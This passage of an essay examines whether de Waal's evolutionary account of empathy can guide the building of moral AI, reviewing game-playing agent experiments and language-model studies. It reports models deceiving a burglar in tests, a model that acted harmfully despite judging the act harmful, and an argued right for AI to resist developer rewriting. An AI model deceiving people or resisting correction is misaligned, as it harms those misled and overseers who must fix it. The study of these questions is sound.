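Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known suggestion of this kind. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He conceded that he didn't know how to do this. De Waal thought that empathy probably began with parental care, since mammal mothers who responded to their young left more descendants than those who did not. The similarity is conceptual, and de Waal did not explain how to produce the instinct in a machine.

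*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026), which doesn't cite de Waal either, considers whether AI might come to share human morality without anyone forcing it to. A model could absorb moral patterns from human writing, or it could arrive at similar norms by *convergent evolution*, the process that gave sharks and dolphins the same streamlined shape. Sekatskaya argues that any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out.

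Her example shows the difficulty, because the rule protects members of the group and an AI might not count humans among them. Sekatskaya raises a related problem, that an AI that no longer needs people could delete whatever moral sense restrains it. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make you stop caring about babies. People who care about them would refuse the pill, even for a reward, and an AI that truly cared about humans would likewise refuse to remove that care.

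This seems right, but it only explains why an AI that already cares would keep caring. Sekatskaya also thinks the care will last only if AI systems have legal protection against developers rewriting them without consent. Granting that right before anyone could tell whether a system's moral sense had turned out well would be dangerous, because it would prevent people from correcting one that hadn't.

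### Training has a different history

Primate empathy evolved among relatives and partners who could return a favour, and a language model in training has neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar argument in his essay "Sympathetic Minds" (2009). People predict one another partly by using their own brains as a model, and they often feel some of what the other person feels. A mind with a different design could predict people accurately without feeling anything for them. On this view, sympathy comes from our particular ancestry, and intelligence alone won't produce it.

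The best reply comes from de Waal's own distinction between process and product. If harsh natural selection could produce kind animals, perhaps a very different process could produce kind machines.

Yudkowsky can answer that a process may produce something other than what it favoured. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Similarly, training that rewards kind behaviour could leave an AI with drives that merely coincided with kindness during training. Kindness to strangers, as de Waal explained it, is a case where such a mismatch turned out well, but his account does not explain how to repeat that result.

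Sekatskaya's point about human writing helps the argument, because a model that learns from that writing starts with a record of what our evolved sympathies led people to say. But the record is also full of cruelty, and as she notes, human feedback then rewards whatever the raters approve of, which may not be good for them.

### Empathy plays favourites

Monkeys and apes care more about those they know, and human empathy has the same bias. It appears in Gonier and colleagues' own example, where they guess that people would think about the virus's effect on themselves, their loved ones and society, "likely in that order". They also ask whose empathy a machine should have, but leave the question open. Hinton's maternal instinct is an extreme case of the bias, since a mother's devotion to her own baby doesn't guarantee that she will treat other people's babies well.

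Defenders can answer that a machine has no relatives, and its designers can decide how much each person counts. Hewson's formula gives equal weight to everyone the model has information about, unlike any ape's feelings. This is a good reply, but the impartiality comes from the formula, not from empathy. The bias could also return in a new form, because a system that understands others by assuming they are like itself will presumably understand other AI systems best.

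### Moral talk comes first

In de Waal's account, feeling came before reasoning. Language models, by contrast, learn to discuss right and wrong from text, before they have done anything or had anyone to care for. Wallach drew a similar contrast in 2007, describing humans as emotional creatures whose higher faculties emerged later and computers as essentially logical platforms. Sekatskaya points out that animals had to find food and avoid predators before they could think complex thoughts, whereas current language models can reason at length but do nothing until someone prompts them. Even Hewson's training plan puts emotional empathy in its last stage, after the model has learned to simulate other minds.

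If the outer layers of de Waal's Russian doll can't exist without the core, a system without that core shouldn't be capable of moral thought. Yuhan Fu, in a University of Sheffield thesis, takes the performance of language models as evidence that machines can engage in moral cognition, and concludes that moral cognition needs no special faculty. That counts against a strict reading of de Waal, though not against his claim about how empathy evolved in mammals.

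An agent can know the moral rules and care little about anyone, as psychopaths do. The philosopher Steve Torrance goes further and argues that only living organisms can feel pleasure and pain, so artificial agents will lack the empathy that moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues take this seriously but reply that only some moral problems require empathy. They count a choice as moral if the agent considers its effects on others, and a machine can make many such choices without sharing anyone's pain. This gives empathy a smaller role than de Waal gave it. It might matter most when a system has to notice an unstated need, or when following a rule could still hurt someone.

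### An origin is not a specification

Even if de Waal was right about where morality came from, it would not follow that engineers should copy it. The same evolutionary history gave people hostility to outsiders as well as loyalty, and choosing between them requires some other standard. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality and moral progress*, point out that anyone who builds an artificial moral system has to choose among differing human value sets. A bottom-up design doesn't avoid the choice, because someone picks the rewards or the training data.

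Wallach and colleagues accept that facts about moral psychology don't determine what is right. They reply that a designer may still need those facts to build an agent that acts well, much as a teacher needs to know how children learn, whatever the curriculum. This reply works, but it treats de Waal's account only as a source of ideas about motivation and leaves the choice of values to ethics and politics.

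The argument that survives is modest. Knowing what is right doesn't by itself make an agent do it, so a moral machine also needs a motive to act on other people's needs. Empathy in mammals shows that such a motive can arise without anyone designing it. This gives engineers a reason to try building something similar, but it doesn't assure them that a system will become kind as it grows more capable. It also doesn't justify leaving out explicit principles, since de Waal never thought building blocks such as empathy were enough.

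## Experiments with empathy and fairness in artificial systems

Several research groups have tried to build something like empathy or fairness into artificial systems, mostly small programs that play simple games. Researchers can remove one motive from such a program, retrain it and see what changes, which primatologists can't do with animals. This comparison can test whether shared feeling drives helping in that system, but it can't show how empathy evolved, because in nearly every case the researchers built the empathy in themselves.

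### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion. For two people, it is

utility = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × surplus

The shortfall is how much less I get than you, and the surplus is how much more. So α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt.

Suppose I have 10 and you have 2. If β is the weight I give to my aversion to having more than you, keeping everything is worth 10 − 8β to me, and an equal split is worth 6. I gain by sharing only if β is greater than 0.5, because each unit I hand over reduces my share by one but narrows the gap by two. At β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 5.2, so I should share. An agent with β = 0 never shares, however strong its aversion to getting less. De Waal ascribed this egocentric kind of fairness to capuchins.

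The formula also quantifies Henrich's objection to the capuchin study. If the cucumber is worth 2 and the partner's grape 10, eating the cucumber is worth 2 − 8α and throwing it away is worth −10α, which is always lower. However envious the monkey is, it should refuse only if refusing also reduces the partner's reward. If refusing would leave both with nothing, the monkey should refuse once α exceeds 0.25.

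In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave these preferences to groups of five agents in two video games. The agents used reinforcement learning: they tried actions and came to repeat the ones that earned rewards. In Cleanup, they earned a point per apple, but apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grew back faster near other apples, and a patch picked bare never recovered. An agent could also fine another, in which case it lost 1 point and the other agent lost 50.

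Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents felt guilt, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected far more. Envy didn't help, because fining a shirker doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt, and one envious agent was enough because it fined those who picked too much. But the fines wasted a huge share of what the group gained. Selfish agents could exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it.

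Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion worked as an early warning. Overpicking hurts the group much later, but it makes rewards unequal straight away. When they delayed the envy or guilt signal, the benefit disappeared.

Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values seem to clash with the example above because these agents compared running totals that faded gradually, so a lead of one apple was penalised again at every time step. If a total kept 95 percent of its value from one step to the next, each apple would count 20 times, and a β of 0.05 would cancel its whole value.

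This experiment tests how a dislike of inequality affects a group whose members already have it. The researchers wrote the dislike into the reward and left open whether simulated evolution could produce it. The result still matters for de Waal's account because envy and guilt had different effects. Envy, the part of this dislike that capuchins might have, sustained cooperation only through punishment. In a separate two-player game, guilty agents gave away their own apples, which selfish agents never did.

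### Catching another agent's pain

Some work on artificial empathy borrows little more than the layered structure of de Waal's Russian doll model. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) cites the model in a framework that puts recognising and expressing emotion at the bottom and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and want, at the top. Arranging software in layers doesn't test whether the upper layers need the lower ones.

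The roboticist Minoru Asada proposed that robots should develop empathy in stages, as children do, and distinguished affective from cognitive empathy. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) adopted this distinction in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* and tried to build affective empathy. Their system closely follows Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, which they cite.

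The agent first needs to feel pain of its own. It moves around a grid and predicts where each step will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls reverse, so that a command to go right sends it left. The prediction is then wrong, and an error of any size counts as pain. The agent turns red, which is its version of crying, and a fraction of a second later it sees its own red colour. Over 100 rounds of training, the network strengthens the connection between seeing red and the cells that turn the agent red, which are linked to the cells that represent pain. When the agent later sees a companion turn red, these connections activate its own pain cells.

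The network also has cells that fire when the agent acts but not when it watches. These cells let the agent register another's pain without turning red and distinguish that pain from its own.

Feng and colleagues then put a second agent in a danger zone that it couldn't leave. When the second agent got hurt, the first learned to go to a switch that opened a way out, and the first agent's own pain stopped when the second recovered.

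This is probably the most faithful translation of the perception-action model into a machine, but it is more a demonstration than a test, because Feng and colleagues ran no comparison agent without the mirror connections and gave the agent no way to escape the sight of its companion. If the agent's only goal were to stop its own pain, looking away would work just as well. The same problem applies to the monkeys that went hungry in 1964.

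*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) compares learning agents that can share food and that act to keep their internal state in balance, as an animal does when it eats. Some could perceive that a partner was in need. Others had their internal state coupled to the partner's, so the partner's hunger affected them directly. Perceiving the need did not by itself lead to sharing. Only coupled agents shared reliably, and those that could also perceive the need shared most sensitively.

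The coupled agents behaved as de Waal would predict, but the coupling meant that a partner's hunger also harmed the agent, so feeding the partner helped the agent itself. The uncoupled agents had no other reason to help. The experiment therefore shows that agents need some motive to help, but not whether that motive has to be a shared feeling.

### The child in the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Yi Zeng's group, describes an experiment based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no reward for saving anyone or for leaving vats intact. It can also fall into a vat itself and stay stuck until the end of the round.

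The agent imagines many goals by assigning random rewards to situations in the grid, and learns from its own experience how well it could achieve each one from any position. An agent stuck in a vat can achieve very little. To judge an action, it puts itself in the trapped person's position and calculates how much the action would improve or worsen its prospects there. The average change is its empathy reward. A similar calculation for its own position penalizes damage, since smashing a vat rules out some goals.

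The researchers trained agents with and without these two terms. The table shows how often each rescued the trapped person in four layouts:

| Layout | Goal reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the agent's path | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Vat off to the side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped route | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
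| Several vats and a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The top left figure shows why it is risky to judge motives from behaviour. An agent with no concern for anyone rescued the person almost every time, because smashing the vat was the quickest way to its goal. When the vat stood to the side, it never rescued the person. The damage penalty, a seemingly sensible safety rule, made the agent leave the person in the vat even when the vat was in its path. With empathy alone, in a simple layout with nobody to save, the agent smashed nearly every vat in its path, but with both terms it left 99.2 percent of them standing.

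Zeng and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as an early demonstration of moral intuition. Tong and colleagues say that their method doesn't depend on the agent understanding human morality. The agent has something closer to a measure of how free someone is to act. This measure works well for a person in a vat, but it would be a poor guide to someone who is grieving.

The experiment is still a problem for a strict reading of the Russian doll model. The agent takes another's position and helps, but it never catches an emotion, so it has something like the outer layer without the core. The designers supplied the motive by adding a term to the reward. De Waal could reply that evolution had no designer to add such a term, so empathy had to develop from emotions that mammals already had.

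### Mirror units in a small network

*Mirror neurons* are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Wyrick (2025) asked whether an artificial network would develop something like them without being designed to, in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation that builds explicitly on the Russian doll model.

In the game Wyrick used, two characters, Frog and Toad, hop across a scrolling landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A player can give up one unit of energy to give the other player two units. The screen scrolls only if both players move forward, so a stranded player holds up both. Wyrick collected about six million positions from random play, wrote a rule that labelled each with roughly the best move for Frog, and trained networks to predict the labels. One network that Wyrick examined closely predicted 92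 percent of the labels correctly.

Four of the 17 units in its first layer became more active when either character was in distress. The activity of one of these units rose from 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was in trouble, by a similar amount when Frog was, and to 0.129 when both were.

Wyrick then traced where these signals went. When they fed into a later unit more or less alone, Frog protected itself by leaping away from rough ground. Frog helped only when they passed through units that also received signals specific to one of the characters, such as a unit that responded mainly to Toad's distress. This fits de Waal's distinction between emotional contagion and cognitive empathy surprisingly well, since an agent looks after itself when it can't attribute distress to anyone and must know who is in trouble before it can help.

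However, the training labels specified when to help, so the network didn't learn on its own that helping is good. Helping usually benefited Frog too. Wyrick inferred the pathways from the strength of the connections. Switching off the mirror units to see whether Frog stopped helping would be a stronger test.

Less encouragingly, the mirror pattern was strongest early in training, when the network had just become competent, and then steadily weakened as its predictions improved. If larger systems behave the same way, empathy that emerges by itself may not last. Wyrick reports similar patterns in transformers, the type of network behind language models, but that doesn't show whether they persist.

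### Teaching a language model to treat others like itself

*Self-other overlap* is the degree to which a brain or a model represents itself and others in the same way. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to increase this overlap in language models. They cite a 2017 review by de Waal and Preston for the idea that such overlap underlies empathy.

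Researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers trained the model to make its internal activity at one layer more similar across the two prompts. A model presumably has no reason to mislead itself, so they hoped this training would stop it from misleading Bob.

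In the test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the same expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. The table shows how often three models pointed him to the wrong room:

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
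| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability fell slightly for the two larger models. In scenarios where the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 percent of the time. De Waal's cognitive empathy requires this distinction between self and other, which training that merged the two completely would have destroyed.

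The effect also carried over to some situations outside the training. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models went from nearly always deceiving Bob to never deceiving him. The smallest model hardly changed and still deceived him 99.7 percent of the time.

These effects are large, but many of them have a simpler explanation. The models may have learned to name the room with the valuable object no matter who asks. It would be useful to compare them with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training on honest answers. The test is also an odd choice, since helping a burglar find the valuables is honest but not obviously kind. It measures deception, and a model could stop deceiving people without caring what happens to them.

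Carauleanu and colleagues ran a second experiment with two simple agents looking for a goal. One agent knew where the goal was and earned a reward for luring the other into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. This is better evidence than the burglar test, because the reward for deception was still in place. The amount of overlap also distinguished honest from deceptive agents, with perfect accuracy given enough rounds of play.

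*Artificial Empathy* (2026), which takes inspiration from this method, calls it intuition-driven and notes that it depends on correctly identifying where a model represents itself and others. With Gemma, for example, the researchers first measured overlap across one type of layer and found no change, although deception had fallen by 90 percentage points. They found an increase only after measuring another type, which makes it less certain that overlap caused the drop in deception.

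### Moral verdicts and behaviour

Other researchers left empathy aside and trained systems directly on moral judgements. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. A user typed in a situation and Delphi answered with a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". It had learned to do this from people's verdicts on other situations.

Colin Allen, who has no connection with the institute, criticised Delphi in a Carnegie Council interview, which wrongly credits the system to OpenAI. Delphi's answers rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved enough people. Allen also got an answer that rated releasing a system like Delphi as unacceptable. Users soon got racist and sexist answers from it, and its makers added warnings that it was only a research experiment.

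His deeper complaint was that the team had rejected explicit moral theories because philosophers had never agreed on one, and then relied on learning alone. They did not consider the hybrid approach he and Wallach had recommended. A principle against genocide would certainly have ruled out the worst answer, but principles would not have helped much with the answer about potatoes, because the system had misread an ordinary sentence.

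Delphi isn't really comparable to a psychopath, even if both have moral opinions with no feelings behind them, because psychopaths generally know what other people consider wrong and Delphi often didn't. Its mistakes are stronger evidence about the language technology of 2021 than about whether moral judgement needs empathy.

Current language models are much better at judging such cases, so researchers can test whether these judgements affect what the models do. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on one test scenario in which a model often judged an act harmful when asked about it separately, but this did not keep it from acting.

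One scenario is enough to show that a model can give the right verdict and still do the wrong thing, but not how often this happens or whether other models would do the same.

A single scenario also doesn't show the cause. De Waal might say that the model knew the rule but lacked the concern that makes people follow it. Or the model may not have made the judgement during the task, since the researchers asked for it separately. They could test this by having the model assess the harm just before it acts. If it still went ahead, a missing motive would be the more likely explanation.
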